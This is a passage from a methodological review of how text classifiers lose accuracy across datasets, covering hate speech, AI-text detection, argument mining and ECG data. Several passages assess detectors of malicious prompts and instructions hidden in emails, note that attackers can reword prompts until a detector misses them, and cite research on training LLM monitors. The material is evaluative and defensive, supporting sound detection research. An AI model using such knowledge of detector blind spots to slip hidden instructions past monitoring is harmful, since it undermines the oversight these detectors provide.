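The tests on six datasets by Wiegand and colleagues suggest the opposite. Classifiers trained on Kaggle (9.6% positive) and Founta (14.1%) did best on the other five datasets, with average F1 scores of 69.7 and 69.4, although these two datasets had among the fewest positives. Wiegand and colleagues attributed this to near-random sampling and a high share of explicit abuse. A low share of positives is not enough by itself, since classifiers trained on Warner (14.3%) did worst, averaging 54.9. Among the three focused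 datasets, the average F1 rose with the share of positives, from 54.9 for Warner to 58.4 for Waseem (35.3%) and 62.6 for Kumar (58.1%).

The two studies report different shares of positives in Founta's data because they used different selections of the tweets. The share is 32% in one, which used 99,996 posts, and 14% in the other, which used 59,357. A dataset's share of positives therefore depends partly on which posts and labels researchers choose to include.

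*Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) notes that studies of this kind have mostly compared entire datasets. The share of positives then varies along with the topics, definitions and sampling method, and four or six datasets are too few to separate their effects. A classifier trained on few positives also tends to flag too little on a dataset like Davidson's, where five tweets in six are abusive, which lowers its macro-averaged F1 even if it ranks the tweets well. Neither study corrected the thresholds for prevalence.

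The experiment on Wikipedia comments avoids most of these problems because it changed the share of positives within a single dataset. Macro-averaged F1 hardly changed, because gains on one class cancelled losses on the other. This suggests that the share of positives mainly affects how readily a classifier flags a text, which can be adjusted afterwards by changing the threshold. The kind of negatives in the training data also mattered. Removing the normal comments about running Wikipedia improved accuracy on both classes, which changing the threshold cannot do.

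## How the loss is measured and reported

A generalisation loss is a difference between two scores, and researchers subtract the cross-dataset score from one of two baselines. Write s(A→B) for the score of a classifier trained on dataset A and tested on dataset B, so that s(A→A) is the in-domain score on A. The drop from the source score is

s(A→A) − s(A→B),

and the shortfall against a native classifier is

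s(B→B) − s(A→B).

In-domain scores can differ greatly between datasets. Wiegand and colleagues measured an in-domain macro-averaged F1 of 70.4 on Kumar's Facebook posts and 88.2 on Kaggle's Wikipedia comments.

| Trained on | Tested on | Score | Drop | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar | Kaggle | 69.3 | 1.1 | 18.9 |
| Kaggle | Kumar | 62.5 | 25.7 | 7.9 |

*Macro-averaged F1 from Wiegand and colleagues, with both losses calculated from it.*

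The drop is the error from using the in-domain score to predict the score on a new dataset. For the Kumar classifier, trained on Facebook posts, the drop was almost zero, but only because the Wikipedia comments in Kaggle are much easier to classify, which hid the classifier's weakness. The shortfall is how much worse a classifier does on the new dataset than one trained on that dataset. A developer who used the Facebook classifier on Wikipedia comments would lose 18.9 points compared with using one trained on Wikipedia comments. In the other direction, the in-domain score is 25.7 points too high as a prediction, but a developer would gain only 7.9 points by labelling Facebook posts and training on them.

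Subtracting one definition from the other gives

drop − shortfall = s(A→A) − s(B→B),

which is the difference between the two in-domain scores and has nothing to do with transfer. For this pair it is 17.8 points, negative in one direction and positive in the other. Over a full table of sources and targets these differences cancel, so the mean drop and the mean shortfall are the same. For the six datasets of Wiegand and colleagues, both are 16.8 points. The choice of baseline matters for single pairs, for the average of one source or one target, and for any study that tests in one direction only.

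Both baselines have weaknesses. The drop compares scores on two different sets of texts, which may differ in difficulty and in the share of positive cases. The shortfall compares two classifiers on the same dataset, but they rarely have equal amounts of training data. The native Kaggle classifier learned from about 281,000 comments in each round of cross-validation and the Kumar classifier from 15,000 posts, so part of the 18.9 points may reflect the difference in training size. Shortcuts or leakage in the target dataset also raise the native score and therefore the shortfall. A poor native classifier lowers the shortfall and can make it negative. On HatEval's official test tweets, the classifier trained on AbuseEval beat the native one by 7.7 points.

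### What each design can show

Using a single external test set takes the least work. It can show that a classifier fails somewhere, but not whether the failure is typical. In *Exploring Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Text Classifiers*, Larson, Singh and colleagues (2021) trained a small language model to sort documents from lawsuits against tobacco companies into categories such as letter, form and resume. It recognised every held-out resume. The team then gathered recent documents from outside the tobacco industry. The classifier recognised 94.0% of the academic CVs found with a search engine, but only 44.3% of a set of internal company resumes. The measured drop would have been 6 points if the team had tested only the CVs, and 56 points if they had tested only the company resumes.

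In the same study, accuracy fell from 89.5% to 30.0% on news articles, but the sample had only 30 articles, so the 95% interval for the lower figure is about 17% to 48%. The new documents also differed in format. The training texts were extracted from scanned pages by character recognition, while the new ones came directly from Word and PDF files. The loss on one external set combines the effects of all such differences.

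For a full train-by-test table, researchers train one classifier on each dataset and test it on all of them. Each row shows one classifier's results across the test datasets, and each column shows every classifier's results on one test dataset. The table gives both losses for every pair of datasets. However, each classifier is trained on a single dataset, but a developer with six datasets would normally train on all of them.

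Leave-one-dataset-out testing is closer to that situation. Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, checked how well it predicts performance on a new source. They used 103,438 electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) rather than texts, from five sources in China, the United States and Europe. They set one source aside to represent a new hospital and estimated performance from the other four, both by ordinary cross-validation on the pooled recordings and by leaving out each of the four sources in turn. They then trained on all four, tested on the fifth, and subtracted the actual ROC AUC from each estimate. They repeated this with every source as the new hospital.

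| Classifier | Pooled cross-validation, mean error | Standard deviation | Leave-source-out, mean error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | +0.112 | 0.113 | −0.006 | 0.137 |
| Transformer | +0.040 | 0.026 | −0.030 | 0.034 |
| Logistic regression | +0.047 | 0.041 | +0.001 | 0.045 |
| XGBoost | +0.068 | 0.033 | +0.004 | 0.026 |

*Error of the estimated ROC AUC, averaged over diagnoses, from Leinonen and colleagues.*

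Pooled cross-validation was too optimistic by 4 to 11 points. Leave-source-out estimates were close to correct on average, but usually varied more than the pooled ones. For a residual network, the estimate for any one new hospital would typically be too high or too low by more than 0.1. Leinonen and colleagues combined bias and variability into a root mean square error, which was lower for leave-source-out with all four classifiers. Leave-source-out tends to be slightly pessimistic, because each estimate comes from classifiers trained on three sources, while the final classifier trains on four. More folds cannot correct this without data from another source.

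The remaining design is to label a random sample of the texts the classifier will process in use. This measures performance at the true prevalence, so nobody has to guess what the new texts will look like. It is expensive when positives are rare, because the sample must be large to include enough of them. The result applies to one platform and one period, and it does not show why a score is low.

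### Asymmetric losses in the detection of AI-written text

A classifier trained on dataset A may do badly on dataset B even though one trained on B does well on A. Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, found such a case with two public datasets of human and AI-written texts. PAN CLEF has 23,707 training texts, many of them fiction. COLING has 610,767, including Reddit posts, Wikipedia articles and scientific papers. They described each text by 30 measurable features, such as sentence length, readability and the share of pronouns, and trained four kinds of classifier on each dataset.

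| Classifier | PAN CLEF to COLING | Drop | Shortfall | COLING to PAN CLEF | Drop | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 76.6 | 20.8 | 0.2 | 78.1 | −1.3 | 19.3 |
| XGBoost | 67.2 | 29.7 | 11.3 | 78.6 | 0.0 | 18.4 |
| Random forest | 74.9 | 21.0 | 5.4 | 80.0 | 0.3 | 15.9 |
| Logistic regression | 76.5 | 19.0 | −1.0 | 82.8 | −7.3 | 12.6 |

*F1 from Pudasaini and colleagues, with both losses calculated from it.*

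XGBoost trained on PAN CLEF fell from 96.9 on that dataset to 67.2 on COLING. The classifiers trained on COLING lost almost nothing on PAN CLEF, and logistic regression gained 7 points. Pudasaini and colleagues suggest that COLING's greater diversity may produce classifiers that transfer better, or that COLING may be the harder dataset, on which every classifier scores lower. Both explanations may be true.

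The shortfalls relative to classifiers trained on the target dataset favour the second explanation, and they reverse the asymmetry. Support vector machines and logistic regressions trained on PAN CLEF did about as well on COLING as those trained on COLING itself, while classifiers trained on COLING scored 13 to 19 points lower on PAN CLEF than those trained on PAN CLEF. Most of the difference between the two drops comes from the in-domain scores. For the support vector machine, the drops differ by 22.0 points, and 20.6 of those points are the gap between its in-domain scores of 97.3 on PAN CLEF and 76.8 on COLING. For XGBoost, the gap accounts for 18.4 of 29.7 points, so some real asymmetry remains.

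A further calculation undermines the good results in the COLING-to-PAN direction. About 64.4% of PAN CLEF's validation texts are AI-written, and the published error rates fit that mix. A program that called every text AI-written would therefore have an F1 of

2(0.644)/(1 + 0.644) ≈ 78.4.

Three of the four classifiers trained on COLING scored between 78.1 and 80.0. They kept their in-domain scores, but those were hardly better than the score of a rule that ignores the text. On COLING, that rule would score about 76.9 if the test texts have the same mix as the development set, and the native support vector machine scored 76.8. Classifiers with such scores may still rank the texts better than chance. ROC AUC would show this, but F1 at one threshold does not.

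### The number of datasets limits what a study can infer

*When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin's study of malicious prompts, reports a pooled leave-one-dataset-out AUC of 0.912, with a 95% interval from 0.911 to 0.915. The interval is narrow because the study has about 105,000 prompts, and it describes how the AUC would vary with other prompts from the same 17 datasets. An interval for a new dataset would have to account for differences between datasets, because accuracy on the held-out datasets ranged from 42.8% to 99.6%.

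A rough version of that interval takes the 17 accuracies as the observations. With M datasets whose scores have standard deviation τ, and σ²/n for the sampling variance of a score from n texts, the variance of the mean score is approximately

τ²/M + σ²/(Mn).

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, the mean accuracy is 80.6% and the standard deviation between datasets, τ, is about 16.4 points. The standard error of the mean is therefore 16.4/√17, or 4.0 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 72% to 89%. Counting the prompts as independent observations would give an interval of about a quarter of a point either way. Ten times as many prompts from the same datasets would reduce only the sampling error within datasets, which is already negligible. For one further dataset, the range is about 45% to 100%, too wide to be a useful forecast. Even this calculation is optimistic, because it treats the 17 results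 as independent although the probes share most of their training data.

The thirteen most common methods for computing confidence intervals, compared in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for 'the' Generalization Error* (2024), aim to cover the error on the distribution that supplied the data, so the error bars that papers usually report are not designed to measure the loss on another group's dataset. O'Connell and Speiser note that intervals based only on held-out results can also omit the variation from refitting the model. Pudasaini and colleagues reported a ten-fold F1 of 0.974 for XGBoost on PAN CLEF, with a standard deviation of 0.003 across folds, and described the low variance as a sign of robust generalisation across splits. On COLING, its F1 was about 0.30 lower, a drop of about a hundred times that standard deviation.

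An average over a few chosen datasets can look more reliable than it is. In *Exploration and Evaluation of Bias in Cyberbullying Detection with Machine Learning*, Root, Jakubowski and Vanamala (2024) trained classifiers on each of three Twitter datasets and tested them on the other two. Macro F1 fell by a mean of 0.222 across the six pairs. The drops ranged from 0.170 to 0.391, and without the largest the mean would be 0.189. The largest drop came from training on a dataset in which 83% of the tweets counted as cyberbullying and testing on Davidson's, in which about 5% did after the label mapping, so some of that drop probably comes from the change in prevalence.

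The measured change also depended on how F1 was averaged across classes. When Root and colleagues trained on an online harassment dataset and tested on Davidson's tweets, macro F1 fell by 0.170, but F1 weighted by class size rose by 0.011. The weighted figure depends mostly on the negative class, which contains 95% of the tweets.

Six pairs from three datasets are not six independent results, because each dataset appears in four of them. The 30 pairs in the table by Wiegand and colleagues, which come from six datasets, are not independent either. One check is to recalculate the average without each dataset in turn. Their mean loss is 16.8 points, and it ranges from 15.0 (without Waseem) to 18.1 (without Founta) when one dataset is left out. The average is fairly stable, although losses for individual pairs range from 1 to 28 points. This check cannot correct for how researchers choose datasets.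 They tend to use well-known, downloadable ones, so an interval over datasets describes other datasets of that sort.

### Pooled scores, thresholds and tuning

Leave-one-dataset-out testing produces a score for each dataset, and which of two classifiers looks better can depend on how the results are summarized. Fomin compared a logistic regression with a small neural network on the same activations of Llama-3.1-8B. Logistic regression had the higher pooled AUC, 0.912 against 0.841, and the confidence intervals were far apart. At a threshold of 0.5, the neural network was more accurate on 11 of the 17 datasets, equal on two and less accurate on four. Its mean accuracy was about one point lower because it found 45.8% of the attacks in LLMail, a dataset of emails with hidden instructions, while logistic regression found 71.4%. Without LLMail, the neural network would have had the higher mean.

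An average gap can also hide large losses on some datasets. The probe was at least 98% accurate on ordinary questions from Dolly and OpenOrca even when it had never seen those datasets, because the questions are so easy to recognise as harmless. Including such datasets brings the average gap closer to zero. Reporting a score for each dataset avoids this problem, provided the table also shows what share of each dataset is positive.

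Results with a fixed threshold and a re-tuned one measure different things. If a developer sets the threshold on the training datasets and keeps it, the result on the new dataset reflects any shift in the classifier's scores. A user without new labels would get this performance. Re-tuning the threshold on the new dataset removes the effect of the shift, so the result reflects how well the classifier ranks the texts. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 cut false alarms on benign prompts from 6.8% to 3.7%, but detection of instructions hidden in documents fell from 66.7% to 53.1%. Comparing two detectors at different false alarm rates is therefore a poor way to tell which is better.

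When a language model does the classifying, changing the wording of its prompt works much like changing a threshold. Fomin asked Llama-3.1-8B to judge prompts under four instructions. Its detection rate for hidden instructions ranged from 11%, with 1.4% false alarms, to 93%, with 18.9% false alarms. Researchers who try several prompts on the target dataset and report the best result have used the target's labels, even though they trained nothing.

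Choices that seem technical can also be tuned on the target dataset. Fomin's probes can read the activations at the end of the user's message or slightly later, just before the model starts its reply. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, accuracy was 43% at the earlier position and 65% at the later one. On LLMail, it was 71% at the earlier position and 29% at the later one. A researcher who picked the better position for each dataset would report 65% and 71%, but no single setting reached both. Choosing a layer by its score on the held-out datasets, as Fomin did for three of the four models, has the same problem.

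A nested design keeps the target dataset out of such choices. For each target, the researcher compares the settings by leave-one-dataset-out testing among the remaining datasets only, then trains once with the best setting and tests on the target. With 17 datasets, this takes 272 fits for each setting instead of 17. That is practical for logistic regression on stored activations, which takes minutes per fit, but fine-tuning large models this way may take too much compute.

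### The Touché 2026 task on argument identification

The Touché competition on argument identification is an unusual external test because it separates a change of text from a change of guidelines. It had ten training datasets and a test set of 340 new tweets. The organisers labelled each tweet three times, once each under the guidelines of TACO (the dataset the tweets come from), PE (student essays) and USELEC (presidential debates). PE and USELEC were among the ten training datasets. Participants also received links to source documents and annotation guidelines where available.

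The ranking uses the mean macro-averaged F1 over the three sets of labels. The mean on held-out sentences from the ten known datasets appears beside it but does not affect the ranking. Four teams submitted eight systems.

| System | Essays (PE) | Tweets, PE guidelines | Debates (USELEC) | Tweets, USELEC guidelines | Tweets, TACO guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
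| Gemma-2-27B, prompted | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Routing between models | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

*Macro-averaged F1 of five of the eight systems, from Touché.*

The fine-tuned Mistral model's score fell 17 points from essays to tweets and 11 points from debates to tweets. The guidelines were the same in both cases, so the loss must come from the texts or from how new annotators applied the guidelines. Its score fell another 11 to 14 points when the same tweets were labelled under TACO's guidelines, which were not used in its training data. Because the tweets did not change, this second loss comes from the labels alone. RoBERTa had smaller losses of both kinds. The prompted systems and the routing system did best under TACO's guidelines, which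 suggests that those labels are easier to match for a system that has not learned another definition.

The eight systems ranked very differently on the known datasets and on the tweets, with a rank correlation of −0.48. The fine-tuned Mistral model went from first on the known datasets to last on the tweets, and GPT-5.2 went from seventh to first. Studies usually find that the ranking of models carries over to new datasets. Here it did not, perhaps because some systems were fine-tuned and others only prompted.

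The system that routed sentences between models came close to the top on both measures. On six known datasets it had the same scores as the same team's fine-tuned Mistral model, and on the tweets it did far better, presumably because it sent them to a different model. High scores from routing may be hard to reproduce on a platform, because every sentence in the competition had its dataset's name in its identifier and texts on a platform do not.

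The three sets of labels cover the same 340 tweets, so they do not count as three datasets, and the test has the same weakness as others with a single target. For a score near 0.8, sampling error alone is about four points either way. The first four systems are within 1.4 points of one another, so their order could easily change on another sample.

### How often papers include a second dataset

Researchers in several fields judge cross-dataset tests to be rare, but they don't give the share of papers that include them. Feger writes in a thesis that most argument mining systems have been validated only on the datasets they were designed for. Pudasaini and colleagues say that few studies of AI-text detection from linguistic features test their classifiers outside the training distribution. Fomin found no earlier work on malicious prompts that held out whole datasets. The closest predecessor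 held out types of attack but trained and tested on the same sources. Wiegand and colleagues name two hate speech detection systems that used information about authors and were evaluated only on the Waseem and Hovy tweets. Three accounts wrote most of the hateful tweets in that dataset.

Papers that include a second dataset often omit information needed to interpret the result. Root and colleagues, for example, report the drop for each pair but not the shortfall. They also choose their classifiers by the highest cross-validated score from a wide search. The best of many scores is usually slightly too high, which makes the drop slightly too large.

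### Whether a second dataset stands in for the real setting

One objection to all these designs is that nobody will use the classifier on another public dataset. The loss on such a dataset may be larger or smaller than the loss in use, and Fomin accepts this as a limitation of his own test.

The measured loss overstates the loss in real use if the target dataset differs from the source in ways that the real setting does not. A platform that wants to find offensive tweets as OLID defines them can ignore the 12.5% of tweets that AbuseEval labels differently. Datasets built by keyword search may also contain harder negatives than a platform's ordinary posts.

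The loss measured between two datasets will underestimate the loss in use if both were collected by the same method. Two datasets that started from the same list of abusive words contain many of the same cues, and a classifier that relies on those cues will transfer between the two and fail elsewhere. Some datasets also share texts. The largest dataset in the study by Root and colleagues came from a pool of seven earlier ones that included 205 of Davidson's tweets, and Davidson's dataset was one of the test sets. The texts a classifier is meant to detect may also be far rarer in use than in either dataset. People who write malicious prompts can change them until they get past the detector, and no fixed dataset measures that.

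The two errors do not justify returning to the in-domain score, which makes the stronger assumption that new texts will come from the same process as the old ones. The objection does limit what a cross-dataset result can establish. A large loss on a dataset with compatible guidelines is good evidence that the classifier has not learned the task in general. A small loss on one dataset is much weaker evidence that it has. One classifier scored 94% on academic CVs but missed more than half of a company's resumes. The leave-source-out estimates for electrocardiograms were right on average because the new source was another collection of the same kind. The best test datasets for a developer are therefore those most like the texts the classifier will handle, and a labelled random sample of those texts is better still.

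### What a report should state

A paper or model description that includes a cross-dataset test should give:

- the in-domain scores on both source and target, so that readers can calculate the drop and the shortfall;
- the score on every target dataset, along with any average and the way it weights the datasets;
- the share of positive cases in each dataset, and the score of a program that gives every text the same label;
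- how each group collected and labelled its texts, and how the researchers mapped the labels onto a common set;
- the result of a search for texts that occur in more than one dataset;
- every threshold, model setting or prompt that the researchers chose with labels from the target;
- the number of datasets, the reason for choosing them, and an interval calculated over datasets instead of texts;
- the stream of texts for which the classifier is intended, and the known differences between it and the targets.

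## How much of the loss can be recovered

Every remedy for the loss gives the classifier something that its source dataset lacked, such as unlabelled texts from the target, texts from other datasets, human labels from the target, or a written definition of the category. If adding one of these removes much of the loss, its absence was probably a cause. Standard remedies barely narrowed the gap for malicious-prompt detectors, and pooling datasets did not close it in argument mining. Hate speech detection allows a closer comparison, because Shubeli and colleagues tried many remedies on the same six transfers.

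### Six transfers with and without new labels

One study trained BERT on Davidson, HatEval and HateXplain in turn and applied each classifier to the other two datasets. For each target dataset, it set aside between 2,671 and 5,000 posts for adaptation and hid their labels until a method queried them. It measured ROC AUC on separate target posts.

The closest equivalent of a native classifier is the source-trained BERT after further training on 2,000 random target posts with human labels. Its mean AUC was 0.891, which is 21.9 points higher than the 0.672 it reached without those labels.

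| Remedy | What it adds | Mean AUC | Shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.672 | 0% |
| Self-training | BERT's own confident labels for target posts | 0.647 | −11% |
| Tri-training | Target labels on which two of three source-trained BERTs agree | 0.703 | 14% |
| Continued pre-training | Unlabelled target posts | 0.711 | 18% |
| Pooling | Labelled posts from both other datasets | 0.731 | 27% |
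| 200 human labels | Labelled target posts | 0.765 | 42% |
| Distillation | Llama-3-8B's confident labels for target posts | 0.861 | 86% |
| Prompting Llama-3-8B | A different model in place of BERT | 0.874 | 92% |
| 2,000 human labels | Labelled target posts | 0.891 | 100% |
| Distillation and 2,000 human labels | Both kinds of label | 0.899 | 104% |

*Means over six transfers, from Shubeli and colleagues, with the last column calculated from them. The human labels are for randomly chosen posts.*

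In self-training, BERT labels the target posts, keeps the labels with a probability of at least 0.85, and trains again on those posts, for up to six rounds. This adds no outside information about the labels, and every confident mistake becomes training data. AUC fell on three transfers, rose on one, and did not change on the two from HatEval, where no post reached the threshold.

In continued pre-training, BERT is trained to predict masked words in the target posts before it learns from the source labels. This exposes it to the target's vocabulary but recovers less than a fifth of the loss, so unfamiliar language was probably not the main cause.

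The team prompted Llama-3-8B with ten wordings of the question and two example posts from outside the target dataset, then averaged the probabilities of a positive answer. Without seeing the target's guidelines, Llama-3 ranked the target posts nearly as well as BERT did after training on 2,000 of their labels. Conflicting guidelines therefore cannot explain most of BERT's shortfall in ranking. BERT mainly lacked broad knowledge of hateful language, which it did not learn from a few thousand posts from one source.

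Guidelines still affect which posts a model flags. Most of the ten wordings ask about offensive as well as hateful language. This suits Davidson, where most of the "hate" cases are tweets that most annotators called offensive, and only 7.3% of Llama-3's confident labels were wrong there. On HateXplain, 35.2% were wrong, and 99% of those errors were false alarms. If 41% of the confidently labelled posts were hateful, as in the test set, Llama-3 wrongly flagged about 59% of the non-hateful ones. Its AUC on HateXplain was still 0.877, because AUC measures only how well the model ranks posts.

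### How many human labels it takes

The table shows that human labels and Llama-3's labels can largely replace each other. Adding Llama-3's labels to 200 human labels raised AUC from 0.765 to 0.865, but adding them to 2,000 human labels raised it only from 0.891 to 0.899.

Combining both kinds of label first beat the best method without human labels at 200 to 800 human labels, depending on the transfer. At 2,000 labels, the best combination for each transfer had a mean AUC of 0.914, which is slightly too high because Shubeli and colleagues chose each combination by its test score. The best single rule reached 0.906. This choice affects the range of 200 to 800 labels less, since one rule, which asks humans to label the posts that Llama-3 was least certain about, achieved it on all six transfers. However, the team checked performance only every 200 labels, and some gains were no larger than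 the variation between training runs.

The method of choosing posts for labelling mattered little. At 2,000 labels, mean AUC ranged from 0.899 for random selection to 0.906 for the best rule. Random selection has the advantage that a developer can hold back part of the sample to estimate prevalence and error rates.

Labels from the target dataset help much less if they come from a different part of it than the texts being classified, as HatEval shows. The main experiment used new splits of HatEval's training data, so the adaptation posts and test posts came from the same distribution. On the official test tweets, where hashtags have a different relationship to the labels, Llama-3's AUC was 0.763. BERT's AUCs on the two transfers were only 0.657 and 0.683, even with 2,000 human labels in addition to Llama-3's labels.

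### Training on several datasets

Pooling source datasets removed 27% of the shortfall in the six transfers. When the team cut each pool to the size of the largest single source dataset, mean AUC was still 0.725, so most of the gain came from the variety of the data rather than its size.

An earlier experiment found a larger benefit. *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (Antypas and Camacho-Collados, 2023) combined 13 datasets of English tweets into one pool. A version of RoBERTa with extra pre-training on tweets had an average macro F1 of 70.7 after training on the whole pool, compared with 61.0 after training on the best single dataset. Training on a balanced sample of the pool, of the same size as that dataset, gave 64.0. But the pool included training tweets from every test dataset, so 70.7 is an in-domain score, while 61.0 comes mostly from cross-dataset tests.

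On 171 new tweets from 2022, the classifier trained on the full pool scored 63.7 and the one trained on the small sample scored 70.6. Only 20 of those tweets were hateful, too few to show which classifier was better. The full-pool classifier is still used as a baseline, for example in *PersonaHate* (2026).

In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) converted 36 English datasets, about 650,000 examples, into questions and answers. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on these examples and called the result HIPPO. Each dataset keeps its own labels, and the prompt asks, for instance, whether a text belongs to one of that dataset's categories. They then trained nine more models, each without the training data of one test dataset.

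| Task and dataset | Qwen3-4B, prompted | Pool without the dataset | Full pool | GPT-5-mini, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misogyny, AMI | 59.8 | 78.4 | 81.0 | 70.9 |
| Sexism, EDOS | 66.7 | 76.0 | 83.7 | 73.0 |
| Hate or offence, HASOC | 71.5 | 70.3 | 76.7 | 72.7 |
| Hate, HatEval | 58.1 | 52.5 | 56.8 | 66.8 |
| Offence, OffensEval | 80.8 | 88.8 | 92.8 | 89.7 |
| Targeted or not, HASOC | 63.4 | 44.0 | 52.8 | 58.0 |
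| Targeted or not, OffensEval | 72.8 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 67.1 |
| Targeted or not, and a second question, HatEval | 33.3 | 29.3 | 80.0 | 35.0 |

*Macro-averaged F1 on eight of the 17 tasks, from Edman and colleagues.*

Over all 17 tasks, two of which ask for generated text, the average score was 50.4 for the prompted model, 56.4 when the pool lacked the target dataset and 70.3 with the full pool. Pooling other datasets thus gained 6.0 of the 19.9 points that the full pool gained over the prompted model, or 30%. This share was about half on the 11 tasks with a close equivalent elsewhere in the pool and about a tenth on the other six.

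On the five detection tasks at the top of the table, the models trained without the target averaged 73.2, and GPT-5-mini averaged 74.6 without any fine-tuning. A stronger general model therefore made up for not having some 600,000 labelled examples, although models trained on the full pool still did better, averaging 78.2.

### What a pool cannot settle

Adding more datasets does not remove the limit that conflicting guidelines place on accuracy. For example, HatEval's guidelines count a tweet as targeted only if it is aimed at an individual, while HASOC's also include groups. In the training data, 51% of HatEval's examples are labeled targeted, compared with 85% of HASOC's and 88% of OffensEval's.

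HIPPO's prompts do not include the guidelines. It scored 29.3 on the HatEval questions without HatEval's training data and 80.0 with it. The full model had probably learned to recognise which dataset a tweet came from, which would help it on datasets with conflicting rules but not on a platform with its own rule.

Adding the guidelines to the prompt might solve this, but Edman and colleagues point out that guidelines with fixed wording would also identify the dataset. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) trained language models on many classification tasks, each with its own prompt. Performance improved on some tasks that were not in the training data, but the models could fail to follow a completely new prompt on the kind of text they had trained on. A platform that rewrites its rules would be using a new prompt on familiar text.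 Mixing general instruction-following data into the training data reduced the failures.

How a dataset defines its labels can greatly affect accuracy, as Davidson's dataset shows. In *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data*, Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) used sixteen datasets in four languages and merged hate, offensive and abusive labels into one positive class. BERT trained on seven other datasets had a macro F1 of 49.4 on Davidson's tweets, where flagging every tweet would give about 45. After training on all sixteen datasets, including Davidson's, it scored 91.4.

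The published average over all sixteen test sets rose from 71.6 to 81.5. It appears to be calculated on all the test texts pooled together, whereas the unweighted mean of the sixteen scores rose from 62.8 to 74.3. On HateXplain, GermEval 2018 and the Vietnamese dataset, where training on the smaller pool already gave good scores, F1 changed by at most 0.3 points. Most of the gain came from datasets that had scored badly until their own training data, or data in their language, was added to the pool.

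Fine-tuning on a pool can make a model worse on a dataset with a different definition. Qwen2.5-14B scored 84.9 on Davidson before fine-tuning and 74.9 after training on the seven other datasets, probably because it learned a narrower definition from them than Davidson's merged label. Yet the same fine-tuning raised pooled F1 from 67.6 to 75.3 on the nine test datasets outside the training pool, nearly as large a gain as on the seven datasets in the pool (67.4 to 76.6). Dang and colleagues set the threshold at the mean predicted probability, which adjusts to the test texts, so a fixed threshold might have given lower scores.

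### Written criteria and a small decision tree

A written definition can also limit what a classifier learns from its source dataset. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) replaces the question of whether a text is hate speech with ten narrower ones based on legal definitions and platform rules. They include whether the text targets a protected group, contains a slur, dehumanises people or wishes them harm, and whether the writer endorses the message or only quotes it. A language model answers each question in a separate call, and a small decision tree then learns from a labelled source dataset how to combine the ten answers.

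The decision tree receives only ten yes-or-no answers, which allow 1,024 combinations. It cannot learn that "football" predicts abuse, because none of the questions is about football. It can still learn the source dataset's way of combining the criteria, such as whether a slur alone is enough to label a text abusive.

For seven of the eight language models tested, the checklist ranked texts better than a direct question on at least four of the five test datasets. With Mistral-24B, the checklist raised AUC by 0.08 to 0.18. The checklist had an advantage in this comparison, because its prompts included examples and explanations that the direct question lacked, and the tree had learned from labelled data.

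Girón and colleagues also fine-tuned the same language models on each source dataset.

| Source dataset | Checklist, source | Checklist, other datasets | Fine-tuned, source | Fine-tuned, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.912 | 0.910 |
| HateXplain | 0.830 | 0.901 | 0.924 | 0.658 |
| Stormfront | 0.934 | 0.863 | 0.934 | 0.809 |

*ROC AUC with Mistral-24B, from Girón and colleagues. The columns for other datasets are means over four.*

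With Mistral-24B, the checklist's score on other datasets varied by 4 points depending on the source dataset, while the fine-tuned model's varied by 25. But Mistral-24B is a favourable case for the checklist. Across the eight models and three sources, fine-tuning had the higher mean AUC on other datasets in 16 of 24 comparisons, including all eight where the source was Measuring Hate Speech, the largest and most varied of the three.

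The team's claim that the checklist is more robust rests largely on relative AUC, the cross-dataset AUC as a percentage of the in-domain AUC. Like the drop from the source score, this measure looks better when the in-domain score is poor. One DeBERTa classifier trained on HateXplain ranked HateXplain's test posts almost backwards, with an AUC of 0.149, and its relative AUC was 194%. The checklist's clearest benefit is that its results depend less on the choice of source dataset, but it needs ten model calls per text.

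### Why small prompted models lost on random tweets

Tonneau and colleagues found that supervised classifiers did better than prompted models of about 8 billion parameters on random tweets, whereas Llama-3-8B did better than BERT in the six transfers. The findings are compatible because the supervised classifiers had different training data. In the six transfers, each BERT was trained on 2,000 to 7,334 posts from one foreign dataset, while the supervised systems tested on random tweets included some trained on data close to the target, such as the Nigerian classifier.

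Under the normal-curve assumption, if 0.7% of posts were hateful, a model with Llama-3's mean AUC of 0.874 would have a precision of only about 6% at 50% recall. BERT's 0.672 would give about 1%. Llama-3 can therefore be much better than a badly transferred BERT and still be of little use on a random stream of posts. A developer can reduce false alarms from a classifier that outputs scores by raising its threshold, but a prompted model that outputs only a label has a fixed false-alarm rate.

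A larger prompted model can be more precise than a smaller fine-tuned one. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) compares systems for finding counterspeech (replies that oppose hate). Several had a high ROC AUC, but only the prompted Llama-3.3-70B had adequate precision, at 0.85. Two fine-tuned RoBERTa classifiers had 0.26 and 0.34, and RoBERTa was also less precise on hate speech. The researchers warn that they may have overfitted to their validation data.

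Comparisons with newer models also require a common measure. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tests GPT-5.1 and the most downloaded classifiers on representative samples, but it reports average precision for the classifiers and precision and recall for GPT-5.1. A fair comparison would use each classifier's precision at GPT-5.1's recall. The Touché competition scored all systems with the same measure, and GPT-5.2 did best on the new tweets.

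### Benchmark texts in pretraining data

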